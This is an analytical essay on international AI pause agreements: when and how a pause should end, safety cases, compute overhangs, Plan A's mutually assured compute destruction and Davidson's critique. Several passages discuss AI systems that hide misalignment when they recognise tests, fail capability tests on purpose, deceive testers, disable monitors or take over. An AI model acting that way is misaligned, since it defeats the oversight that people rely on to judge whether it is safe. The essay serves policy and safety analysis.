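In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself and lists many ways that pauses, and calls for them, could go wrong. But under Bostrom's model, launching at once is the best choice in many cases, and readers could easily take that as support for companies already racing.

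The results also depend on very large benefits for people alive now. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the 9.4-year wait would become about 19 years. The model counts only deaths, so a launch would count as a success even if a misaligned AI or a dictator ruled everyone forever but kept them healthy.

The most serious objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. If everyone dies, the loss includes everyone who might have lived later, perhaps over millions of years. A few decades of delay matter very little by comparison, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Some readers wondered why his emphasis had changed, since he called reducing such risks our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

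Bostrom hasn't abandoned that view. When he posted the paper online, he said he had also planned to analyze what timing would minimize the risk to humanity's future. He left this out because the paper was already too long, but said that anyone looking for the best timing overall would have to consider it.

One defence of the paper is that governments rarely give much weight to people who might be born thousands of years from now. Voters often care little even about living people in other countries. A model based on existing people's interests may therefore be closer to how politicians decide, and may even give people abroad more weight than politicians do.

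But that is a prediction about politics and doesn't justify ignoring future people. Counting them makes the wait much longer. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. The formula for humanity as a whole, with a yearly risk of 0.1% from other catastrophes, gives about 38 years. A pause is unlikely to hold that long at the rate Lifland expects, so people who care most about future generations have the strongest reason to make the agreement last.

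People alive today also disagree with one another. Those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for it. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best pause shorter. Many old people would accept some delay for their grandchildren's sake, but he points out that younger people might want to hurry to save their parents.

### Fixing the date in advance

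These calculations assume that people know how dangerous a launch would be, which they won't. In another version of his model, Bostrom starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch soon if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

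A fixed date can't do this, although governments may find it easier to sign an agreement for ten years than one with no end. An expiry date also lets them leave without breaking any promise, as the United States and Russia could when New START ran out. An agreement that continued until its members chose to end it would avoid that problem.

The tests in the model are also weak. A system whose risk stayed at 20% would pass three tests in a row 51% of the time, compared with 73% for one whose risk stayed at 10%. Officials could conclude from good results that a system was probably not terrible, but not that it was safe enough to launch.

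## Who decides that the pause is over, and on what evidence?

A pause with no fixed end date lasts until somebody with the authority to end it believes that people can build more capable AI safely. Most plans describe that moment in a sentence or two. Scher and colleagues offer the fullest list, though they leave the details open to debate. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once:

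- alignment researchers have a record, going back years, of solving the problems in their field
- there is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls limit misuse and stop dangerous systems from spreading
- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI further, and proceeds with due caution

World leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. However, the list wouldn't bind the signatories, because it appears in the drafters' discussion, not in the articles, which give the agreement unlimited duration.

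The other published conditions are shorter:

| Plan | What must be true before development resumes | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The four conditions above | Track record, expert agreement, working institutions |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in" | Expert agreement, public vote |
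| PauseAI's proposal | Somebody can guarantee safety, and AI is under democratic control | Proof, public vote |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | "Compelling evidence" of safety, and governance in place | Safety case |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The risk of losing control is below a set limit | Safety case with a number |
| Plan A | High confidence that superintelligence would be aligned | Safety case, and the judgement of trusted AIs |

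### What would satisfy each condition?

Strictly speaking, the guarantee PauseAI demands would require a mathematical proof of how the system will behave. Even with such a proof, officials could approve a dangerous system if the specification used in the proof left something out. And if nobody can specify what "safe" means for a superintelligence, nobody will ever meet the demand.

A safety case is more flexible because it can combine several kinds of evidence. Developers can argue that a weak model isn't able to do serious harm, and that their safeguards would contain a stronger one even if it tried. Neither argument works well for a superintelligence, which would be better than its developers at finding holes in the safeguards, so they would have to show that it wouldn't try to do harm.

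In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes a proposal under which outside auditors would halt a company's work until it answered their objections. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a safety case for any model capable enough to be dangerous. Without a mature science of risk, the auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover expects that dangerous development would probably continue with the auditors' approval, but also warns that they could delay development for too long.

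This objection is weaker under an international pause, because auditors would have much more time. But time alone wouldn't give them a theory of what makes a safety case convincing. The AI Futures Project published Westover's article on its blog, although its Plan A would require regulators to judge safety cases for years. Westover responds that governments should treat a safety case as one input to a broader judgement, which would also consider, for example, whether spies could steal the system.

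Researchers could establish a track record by predicting how each new model will behave and then checking whether they were right. Suppose they train 20 generations of models without a serious alignment failure. If each generation had the same independent chance of failing, this would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 14%. Researchers could also build an impressive record by choosing easy problems. And under MIRI's limits, the record would cover only fairly weak models, so a sceptical government could always dismiss it.

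The October 2025 statement does not define "consensus". A reasonable test would be a survey in which 90% of alignment researchers endorsed a method, but most of them would have read the same papers, so they could all make the same mistake, and people who doubted the method might already have left the field. If near-unanimity were required, a few determined sceptics could prevent a restart forever.

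There is no such agreement yet. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable" and that it was possible to build AI safely. Lifland replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that high confidence in aligning superintelligence was more than a year or two away, even with AIs helping. Neither is a neutral judge, since Amodei runs an AI company and Lifland helped write Plan A.

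A public vote would show whether people accept the risk, which matters because they would all be exposed to it, but not how large the risk is. Voters might approve a restart because companies had promised cures for their illnesses, or reject a safe one because they feared for their jobs. China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so governments would also have to agree on what "strong public buy-in" means there.

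### Evidence about a system that doesn't exist

Except for the vote, all of these conditions depend on predicting how a superintelligence would behave before anyone has built one. Engineers also have to predict how a new bridge will behave, but they can test its materials and calculate how it will carry a load. Alignment researchers can study weaker AIs, but a method that works on those may fail on a system that thinks in ways the researchers don't understand.

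Concealment makes this worse. The most important thing to know about a powerful AI is whether it would take control if it could. Testers can't safely give it a real opportunity, so they have to stage one. An AI that recognizes the test may behave well because it is being tested, even if it would take control given a real opportunity. As Kokotajlo said in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, developers can't simply test for this kind of fault.

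A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the chance, before any testing, that a system is misaligned, and *h* the chance that a misaligned system passes one test. If aligned systems always pass, then after *n* passes in a row:

chance of misalignment = *m* × *h*ⁿ ÷ (*m* × *h*ⁿ + 1 − *m*)

Suppose *m*, the chance that a system is misaligned before testing, is 20%. If each test has a 50% chance of exposing a misaligned system, ten passes reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1 in 4,000. If each test has only a 1% chance of exposing it, ten passes reduce the chance of misalignment to 18%, and a hundred reduce it to 8%. If a misaligned system recognizes every test and hides its misalignment, the chance stays at 20% however many tests the system passes.

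Good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of safety as systems get better at recognizing when they are being tested. A long record of good behaviour has the same weakness, and so does any expert consensus that relies on it. Tests of ability also become less reliable, because a system could fail on purpose to seem less dangerous.

Proofs are more reliable than behavioral tests because they don't depend on how the system chooses to act. Examining a model's internals could also help, as long as the model can't influence what the examiners see. Researchers might learn how training produces goals by studying models too weak to hide anything, but they would still have to assume that stronger models work the same way.

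A system that lies to its testers or tries to disable a monitor still gives officials a good reason to refuse permission. Test results are therefore much better grounds for extending a pause than for ending it. But officials only get this evidence if companies run the tests, and Westover points out that a rule blocking any model judged dangerous would discourage companies from giving models tasks on which they might misbehave.

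### Does MIRI's agreement have an exit plan?

One defender of Plan A said the agreement would create an international body with the power to change the rules. That body could make the necessary judgement calls once researchers had credible safety cases. The defender thought any more detailed plan written now would be rather fake, and that people who knew more should decide later.

The critic answered that a body that began approving new training would in effect be running Plan A. The critic also thought people could already say something about which safety cases might work. For example, a case based on containing an AI might justify the next step up in capability, even if it couldn't justify building superintelligence. But the critic's main complaint was still that a halt would slow alignment research.

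The defender is right that nobody can write the technical standard today. But negotiators don't need new science to settle who may submit a safety case, who reviews it, how long the review may take, and what happens if the reviewers disagree. The draft agreement sets deadlines for answering an accusation of cheating, but not for answering a request to resume.

It does establish who would decide. The United States and China could amend the agreement by consensus in the Executive Council. They would have to explain a proposed amendment to the other members, who could send recommendations but not vote. Every three years, all members could attend a conference to review how the agreement was working.

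The pause could also end without any formal decision. If neither government objected, the Technical Body could raise the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, then raise it again a few years later, each time on the grounds that the step was small. The council appoints its head for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss the head at any time. A head who wanted a second term would have reason to give both governments the answer they wanted.

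### A wider body

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would give the decision to an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would oversee audits of large models and of their developers' information security and internal governance, and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

The Observatory's treaty differs from MIRI's agreement mainly in its default when nobody is sure. It lets developers continue unless the institutes object, whereas MIRI's agreement makes them wait until two governments agree. The evidence about superintelligence will probably be ambiguous, so this default could matter more than the wording of the standard.

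*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a board of technical experts to oversee a single national project. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. The project would have to present a safety case before passing each checkpoint, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. This would separate the people who judge the evidence from those who want to build the system. An international version would need its authority from a treaty, since China wouldn't accept a board that answered to Congress.

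The number of judges also affects how often they make mistakes. Suppose each one has a 30% chance of approving a flawed safety case and a 30% chance of rejecting a sound one, and they err independently:

| Rule | Flawed case passes | Sound case passes | Flawed case passes within ten yearly attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 9% | 49% | 61% |
| Majority of fifteen | 5% | 95% | 40% |

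The larger group does better on every measure. In practice its advantage would be smaller, because all fifteen would read the same safety case and might miss the same flaw. Small countries might also trade their votes for access to the new system.

The last column shows a problem for both. A government or company that keeps submitting a flawed case will probably get it through a council of two within ten years. It helps that judges would remember why they had rejected the case, but the developers would also learn which arguments the judges liked. A rule against resubmitting a case without important new evidence would make it harder to get a flawed case approved through repeated attempts.

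### Bargaining case by case

Plan A has no formal voting rule. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan as saying that governments will see all AI research and, if they dislike something, will "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". In one scene from the AI Futures Project's scenario, Xi and the American president threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban a training practice if the United States bans it too. In general, a practice is banned everywhere when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

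One critic called Plan A only half a deal, because each power could destroy the other's data centres but they would have no agreed way to resolve a disagreement before it reached that point. Governments normally sign agreements so that they don't have to settle every dispute by threats. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure that is supposed to constrain strong countries as well as weak ones. The critic doubted that the gap in Plan A was an accident, because a procedure that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

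Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had made the best choice. They would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one, and might work on the question themselves later. Even without one, he argued, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would significantly improve on the present situation, in which nobody outside a company can see what it is doing.

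That is a good defence of Plan A as an alternative to a race, but it doesn't show that governments would sign the deal. The critic thought the missing procedure would deter them. During the Cold War, each side could at least use radar to detect whether the other had launched its missiles. The warning of a dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagreed, and a government might reasonably fear that its rival would use their report as an excuse.

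Bargaining also works better for decisions that can be reversed. If governments ban a harmless training method, they can allow it again a year later. The decision to build superintelligence may be impossible to reverse, and under Plan A each country's influence would depend on its power rather than on the quality of its evidence. The AI Futures Project calls the deal a recommendation but its effects predictions, so it is predicting that governments would reach wise decisions by bargaining. In an appendix on how the deal might fail, it does imagine regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate the risk in a safety case because they want to succeed.

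### A safety case comes before the council

Suppose a halt like MIRI's has lasted twelve years. China has a third as many registered chips as the United States, and the gap is growing, so its leaders would rather resume now than later. Chinese scientists submit a safety case for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times the limit. Their evidence is a decade of experiments on small models, a new method for reading a model's goals, and a long series of tests in which every model behaved well.

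The Chinese government has a reason to make the case look stronger than it is. It could leave out failed experiments or choose reviewers who already agree with it. American reviewers would need the records of every experiment, including the failures, and enough computing power to repeat the important ones.

The American government's interests are less clear. It has more chips, so it would probably lead after a restart, and its companies would be pressing it to agree to one. But the pause also protects its lead, and its officials could find some fault with any safety case if they wanted to refuse a restart. They might even accept that the case was sound but refuse to agree until they got a concession on trade.

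China could then threaten to leave. The agreement would require it to give up its large clusters first, but it might keep them and dare the others to act. Suppose American leaders value a safe restart at 0.8, a continued pause at 0.6, a race after China leaves at 0.3, and a catastrophe at 0. Let *s* be the chance that the restart is safe. If they are sure that China will stay, they should approve when:

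0.8 × *s* > 0.6

This requires *s* to be above 75%. If they think China is 50% likely to leave after a refusal, refusing is worth only 0.45, and they should approve when *s* is above 56%. China has lowered the standard by 19 percentage points without providing new evidence.

The numbers are invented, and most people would find even a 75% chance of safety appalling. Leaders who thought a catastrophe was far worse than any political defeat would demand a much higher *s*. But they would also fear a race more, so the threat could still influence them.

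Negotiators could reduce these pressures by settling the review procedure when they sign, before either country knows who will want to resume. Each country's scientists could look for flaws in the other's safety case and publish what they found. The procedure could require a government that opposed resuming to state what evidence would change its mind, so that it couldn't keep inventing new objections. The globally monitored project on MIRI's list would also help, because if only a joint project could resume training, China would have less to gain from an early restart and the United States less to lose.

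### A ban that nobody chose

A pause becomes permanent if governments demand proof of safety before ending it and nobody can supply that proof. In 2023, one opponent of long pauses estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He expected governments to extend even a temporary pause by default, because developers couldn't prove that an AI wasn't hiding its intentions. He doubted they could prove this within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

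In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut down some of its nuclear power plants for three months. The temporary shutdown became a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. In the United States, building reactors has remained legal, but nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. They resumed them within a few years, after agreeing on precautions that matched the danger of each type of experiment, and American officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. In 2014, the American government paused funding for some research on making viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later, when it introduced a new review process.

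The DNA case is encouraging, but those biologists could start with small experiments and learn from the results. Governments could do the same for AI below superintelligence, by allowing particular systems or slightly larger training runs once good evidence supported them. This would not make the step to superintelligence any easier to reverse.

Supporters of a halt reply that leaders can lower its standard. Scher and colleagues don't demand proof, and they designed their agreement to allow a long halt even if leaders later decided that a shorter one was acceptable. If the agreement were about to collapse, a council could reasonably approve a system that it would otherwise have rejected. This is a fair answer to the claim that a strict standard must last forever. But under a consensus rule, both governments would have to agree to lower the standard, so either could keep the ban in place alone.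 The power to lower the standard would also allow a desperate or overconfident council to approve a flawed case.

Wrongly approving is the more serious mistake, because the council may not get another chance. It can reconsider a wrong refusal at the next review, although people may die because of the delay. It therefore makes sense to start with a very strict standard and relax it only for reasons the council is willing to publish.

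Some people would welcome a permanent pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) lists possible strategies for a global pause, including steps to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. Governments that want superintelligence eventually should find out early whether their partners intend the pause to be permanent. The conference every three years would be a good time to do this, if each council member had to report which conditions remained unmet and what evidence would satisfy it. If a government couldn't name any evidence that would change its answer, the others would know that the pause they had joined was in effect a ban.

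## How can development resume without a sudden jump?

During a pause, chipmakers may keep selling chips, and researchers may find better methods that the rules keep them from using in large training runs. Researchers call such a stock of unused chips and methods an overhang. If developers used all of it at once when governments lifted the pause, AI could improve as much in a few months as it otherwise would have in several years.

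### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments cap the size of training runs and restrict nothing else. Companies keep buying chips because they need them to run existing models for customers. Researchers keep inventing methods and testing them on small models. When governments lift the cap, a developer can move its chips to one enormous training run that uses all the new methods.

The two gains multiply. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and better methods make training roughly three times as efficient each year. If both trends continued for five years under the cap, effective compute could jump by a factor of:

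3.3⁵ × 3⁵ ≈ 391 × 243 ≈ 95,000

The size of the jump depends on what else governments stop:

| What governments stop | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Possible jump after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 391-fold | 243-fold | 95,000-fold |
| Large runs and research on methods | 391-fold | None | 391-fold |
| Large runs and chip production | None | 243-fold | 243-fold |
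| All three | None | None | None |

These are upper limits. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and researchers would make slower progress without large experiments. Developers wouldn't have better AI than they would have had by that date without a pause, but they would skip the stages in between, when people might have noticed a fault while the AI was still too weak to do much harm.

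Stored chips are easier to manage than unpublished methods, because inspectors can count the chips and governments can release them for training a few thousand at a time, while nobody can count the ideas that researchers have kept to themselves. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected people to keep working in private during a pause and then release years of results as soon as it ended. The first new model would also benefit from the tools that companies had built around the old ones.

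MIRI's draft is close to the last row of the table. It would ban research on better training methods and better chips, but monitored factories could keep making chips of existing designs. At the recent rate of growth, the chips that factories add each year equal about 1.2 times the existing stock. Another reader thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. If that is right and annual output stayed constant, the stock would level off at about 5 × 1.2 = 6 times its present size.

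Some people would rather the number of chips fell during a halt. One reader noticed that Plan S lets chip factories expand and chip research continue, and thought this could make the halt worse than no halt, because AI would improve so much faster once it ended. If governments reduced the number of chips instead, development would restart slowly even if nobody was controlling it. Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare's podcast that AI research with a tenth of the chips would go about a third as fast.

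A more drastic suggestion was to stop making the machines that print advanced chips, gradually retire the existing ones, and buy back the chips already in use, until computing returned to roughly its 2005 level. Rebuilding the industry might take nearly a decade. China has been trying to build the most advanced of these machines since about 2019, had a prototype by 2025, and hoped to make working chips with it by 2028. A Plan A co-author found the idea promising but wanted a study of how fast countries could rebuild. Voters would also be much harder to persuade of this proposal than of a pause in AI, since it would affect all computers.

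### Davidson's criticism of Plan A

Plan A would instead hold back new methods and raise AI's capability mainly by adding chips. Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) that this could make a failed deal very dangerous. He compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study and guide the fire.

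Chips are the main resource that could fuel a sudden jump. Companies and researchers would be using them to run AIs, but a country that broke the deal could switch them to AI research and start an intelligence explosion.

Davidson's calculation uses two estimates from Plan A. The first is that computing power grows about fivefold a year for four years from 2030, then about 60% a year until 2040. That is roughly 100-fold growth by the start of 2033 and nearly 100-fold again by 2040, or about 10,000-fold altogether.

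The second estimate is that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase by 2033 would therefore make the explosion 5² = 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

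Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, a factor of three instead of five. The results are very sensitive to this number:

| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in chips | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 | 3 months | 23 days |

The figures for 2040 are probably too short, because some research takes a fixed amount of time however many chips are available. If such work makes up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take at least about 18 days, even in 2040. On the other hand, if the deal collapsed late, the explosion would start from more capable AI. Plan A forecasts that getting from expert level to superintelligence would take only about two months even without the extra chips.

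An intelligence explosion lasting a single day is hard to believe, but one lasting a few weeks is plausible, and governments would struggle to respond in that time.

Unused methods would also build up under Plan A, because companies would publish even the discoveries that member countries had forbidden them to use. A country that left could start using these almost immediately. Davidson also points out that as the 2030s went on, more companies and countries would have enough chips for a fast explosion. Each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

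How much harm this does depends on how dangerous an ordinary race would be. If a race were 99% likely to end in human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that didn't exist before. Lifland estimates that a race at nearly full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, so extra speed could add at most 25 percentage points.

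### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would build their new data centres so that either country could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Both would keep the chips they had before the deal, so destroying the new data centres would return the world to roughly its earlier level of computing power.

Kokotajlo described two ways of doing this to Lawfare. One is to build kill switches into the data centres and give both governments access to them. The other is for the United States to put its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and for China to put its own in Canada. In a conflict, each country could easily seize the other's sites, and the owners would presumably destroy their chips first.

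He calls this a fail-safe and thinks Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk. If a deal collapsed with no such arrangement, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that could start a world war. Kokotajlo hopes that a simpler way to destroy the chips would make it easier for governments to do so without escalating to war.

Under Plan A, countries would deliberately make their own data centres easy to destroy. The idea builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that describes a world in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI.

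Readers raised practical problems. One pointed out that Mongolia's whole power grid supplies only about two gigawatts. An author replied that the data centres would need new power stations wherever they were, so companies might as well build those in Mongolia. Another critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were put there because the United States could easily attack them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the voters would accept them if the economic benefits were large enough.

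Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, liked that a government using the safeguard would shut down computing for everyone, including itself. He prefers this to a system in which a few powerful governments or companies could cut off their enemies and exempt themselves.

### Davidson's three doubts

Davidson's first doubt is whether inspectors could detect an intelligence explosion in time. If one takes only weeks or days, they would have to discover it almost immediately, with very few mistakes, while the country responsible tries to mislead them. Expert-level AIs could help a cheating country find weaknesses in the monitoring. He suggests that developers everywhere should train their AIs to refuse to help with this, although inspectors would still need AIs to find and fix those weaknesses.

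The second is about speed. Even after detecting a violation, the other country might need several days to destroy the data centres. Davidson suggests that no country should keep military forces near its own sites. The problem becomes harder when more than two countries have enough chips. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones that only China could reach.

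Davidson worries most about whether countries would be willing to destroy a violator's data centres, and the comparison with nuclear weapons fails here. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States and Russia from attacking each other. If China feared that the United States would retaliate against its data centres, it would hesitate to destroy American ones after a US violation, and the violation would continue.

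A country that has only detected a violation may also have more to lose by retaliating than one that has suffered a nuclear attack, because its whole economy is still intact.

It would give up much of that economy. Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because factories could soon replace the chips and robots could replace the factories. Plan A therefore also puts new factories and robots where the rival could destroy them, and Davidson thinks most of the physical economy would be lost with them. Acting would also leave China further behind the United States in computing power. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has more than half as much as the United States, but it would have a tenth as much if both countries went back to the chips they had before the deal.

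So China would act only if its leaders were very afraid of an uncontrolled AI. Suppose the destruction would cost them 30% of everything they value, and that an unchecked explosion has a 50% chance of costing them all of it. If *a* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, they should act when:

0.5 × *a* > 0.3

They would have to be more than 60% sure. If they thought an explosion had only a 25% chance of ending in disaster, they shouldn't act even if they were certain. These numbers are invented, but they show that better detection can't make up for leaders who aren't worried enough. Leaders might also have only a few days to decide.

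Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin both countries. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one in ten years. It also seems odd to give AIs this power under a plan meant to avoid relying on AIs that people can't yet trust.

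Davidson had already raised the problem when he read a draft, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if inspections and the safeguard are both reliable and covert projects are dangerous enough to justify it.

Kokotajlo answers the third doubt by saying that governments would destroy the data centres only as a last resort, when they feared that the other side would build superintelligence and attack. Leaders who were that afraid probably would act. But a government that cheated carefully would try not to frighten anyone, and the other government might have only ambiguous evidence until it was too late.

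Even if the safeguard worked perfectly, it would remove only chips. People would still know every method they had discovered since 2030, and companies would still have better AIs than before the deal.

### Adding chips or adding methods

Davidson proposes instead that governments freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. They would ban new data centres and chip factories, so a country that broke the deal would have much less computing power.

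The main drawback is that the resulting AI might be harder to align. Developers with plenty of chips can build huge models that write out their reasoning in words, but having fewer chips would push them toward more efficient designs such as neuralese, which people can't read. Davidson accepts that this drawback is serious, but argues that somebody will have to learn to align such systems eventually.

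New methods also help covert projects more than new chips at legal companies do. A hidden project gains nothing when legal companies install ten times as many chips, but if it steals a method that makes training ten times as efficient, it can do as much as a project ten times its size that lacks the method. Davidson suggests improving security, favouring methods that work only on a very large scale, and designing software to run badly on any chips other than those in legal data centres.

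He isn't sure which route is safer, but would start with methods because it would be easier to change course. Governments could add chips later if they found they couldn't trust the new designs. If they started with chips and then found the safeguard was unreliable, they would have to destroy very valuable data centres, and few people would agree to that.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody can destroy a method. If the new designs turned out to be dangerous, governments could forbid them, but the designs would remain in people's heads and on their computers. Adding chips at that point would make the designs even more dangerous.

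Davidson's route has one strong practical advantage. The reader who imagined the dispute over an Indian company's training method was much more confident that officials could control chips, factories and chipmaking machines, because these are physical objects. If that reader is right, governments could enforce a limit on chips even if they regulated training methods badly.

Growth through methods is better if the main risk is that a member will openly break the deal, and growth through chips is better if the main risk is a covert project. Plan A estimates that the deal is much more likely to fail within five years than a covert project is to reach expert level undetected before 2040, which seems to favour Davidson's route.

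### Small steps

Governments could release either chips or methods in small steps. A single step might go like this:

1. Regulators raise the training limit by a fixed factor, for example three.
2. Developers train a model at the new limit with methods they have used before, after recording what they expect it to be able to do.
3. Testers compare the model with the forecast and look for signs of deception or attempts to escape control.
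4. If the results are good, people use the model for several months before the next step. If not, regulators restore the old limit.

Developers would need to introduce new methods one at a time, separately from increases in compute. If a developer used ten times as much compute and three new methods at once, and the model began to deceive its testers, nobody would know which change was responsible. Regulators could plan these steps more easily if researchers had to register their discoveries during the pause, although some would probably keep their best ideas secret.

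A large overhang makes this much slower. If *J* is the size of the possible jump and *f* is the factor for each step, then:

number of steps = ln *J* ÷ ln *f*

For the 95,000-fold jump after a five-year cap on training alone, threefold steps would take:

ln 95,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 10.4, or 11 steps

At one step a year, the restart would take more than twice as long as the pause. The agreement would have to hold the whole time, because any country that left could skip the remaining steps. If chips had increased only sixfold, as might happen under MIRI's draft, two steps would be enough.

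Equal increases in compute may not produce equal increases in ability. Developers might triple the compute several times with little change, then triple it again and get a model that can do something new and dangerous. This is a good reason to take small steps, but even a small step could produce a system that people can no longer contain.

Plan A already includes a version of this approach, since countries would gradually raise its ceiling on capability. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author said that if people couldn't safely control AIs up to expert level, the world would have to pause at a lower capability level.

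The option to stop after each step helps only if people are willing to use it. In the reactions Mowshowitz collected, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut AI development down. He also thinks people would probably push ahead despite the warnings. By then, companies would have built data centres for the next model, and their customers would be waiting for it. Regulators could reduce the pressure to continue by forbidding companies to build for a step before it is approved, though the companies would complain about the delay.

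### A planned ending and a collapse

If a pause ends as planned, inspectors remain at the data centres, everyone knows the next limit, and a bad test result can delay the move to it. If the agreement collapses instead, the inspectors may be the first to leave, as they were under New START. Each government would then have to guess how its rival was using its chips, and would have good reason to use its own as fast as possible.

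The plans would leave the world in very different positions if they collapsed early. The table assumes three years of growth at the rates used above, and that MIRI's research ban would cut progress on methods to a tenth:

| Plan | Chips compared with the start | Methods compared with the start | What else the plan would leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs only | Up to 36 times as many | Up to 27 times as efficient | Three years of safety research on old models |
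| MIRI's halt | Up to 4.6 times as many | About 1.4 times as efficient | Similar research, and experience with inspections |
| Plan A, if the safeguard fails | About 100 times as many | Better, with some dangerous ones unused | More capable AIs and the alignment research they had done |
| Plan A, if the safeguard works | About the same | Better, with some dangerous ones unused | The same AIs and research, but a ruined economy |
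| Davidson's route | About the same | As good as regulators had allowed, or better | More capable AIs that may be harder to understand |
| Dismantling the chip industry | Fewer | Probably a little better | Perhaps 10 to 20 years before a full race could restart |

The cap on training alone does worst, because it would allow an almost thousandfold jump in effective compute with nothing to slow it down. MIRI's halt would leave the world closest to where it started, which is reassuring if the deal fails, but researchers would have had less help from AI. One of Plan A's authors argued that even a slow race after the deal collapsed might be a poor result if people had done little useful work during it.

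Plan A would leave more behind if it collapsed, but the danger would grow before most of the benefits arrived. Computing power would be up 100-fold by the start of 2033, whereas AIs would not reach expert level until 2035. A collapse between those dates would give countries most of the speed that Davidson fears, without the expert AIs whose research is supposed to justify the risk. China would also be much closer to the United States than before. Plan A could reduce this problem by delaying most of the new data centres until governments had tested the safeguard, for example by shutting down a few sites at short notice and checking that the chips had stopped.

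MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, which is a milder protection against the same danger. It might work for a small country with a few data centres, but probably not for the United States or China.

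## Who controls superintelligence after the pause?

If the pause holds, researchers solve alignment, and governments restart development in small steps, the resulting superintelligence would reliably pursue the goals somebody gave it. It would help that person even if they wanted to rule for life.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a major difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic power struggles. A president can't easily become a dictator by threatening to bomb American cities. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AIs and robots did those jobs, people's refusal would matter much less. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour.

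### A joint laboratory or a monitored project

*A Narrow Path* proposes a joint laboratory, GUARD, that would do the most advanced AI work but stop short of superintelligence. A country could refuse to join, but it would not get the results, and even members would get only what the laboratory released.

The host country would be in the best position to seize control of GUARD. Sending in troops might give its government a decisive advantage, whereas Switzerland and France would gain little by taking over CERN's particle accelerator. Members could reduce the risk of a seizure by dividing the chips and model weights among several countries, so that none could run the systems alone.

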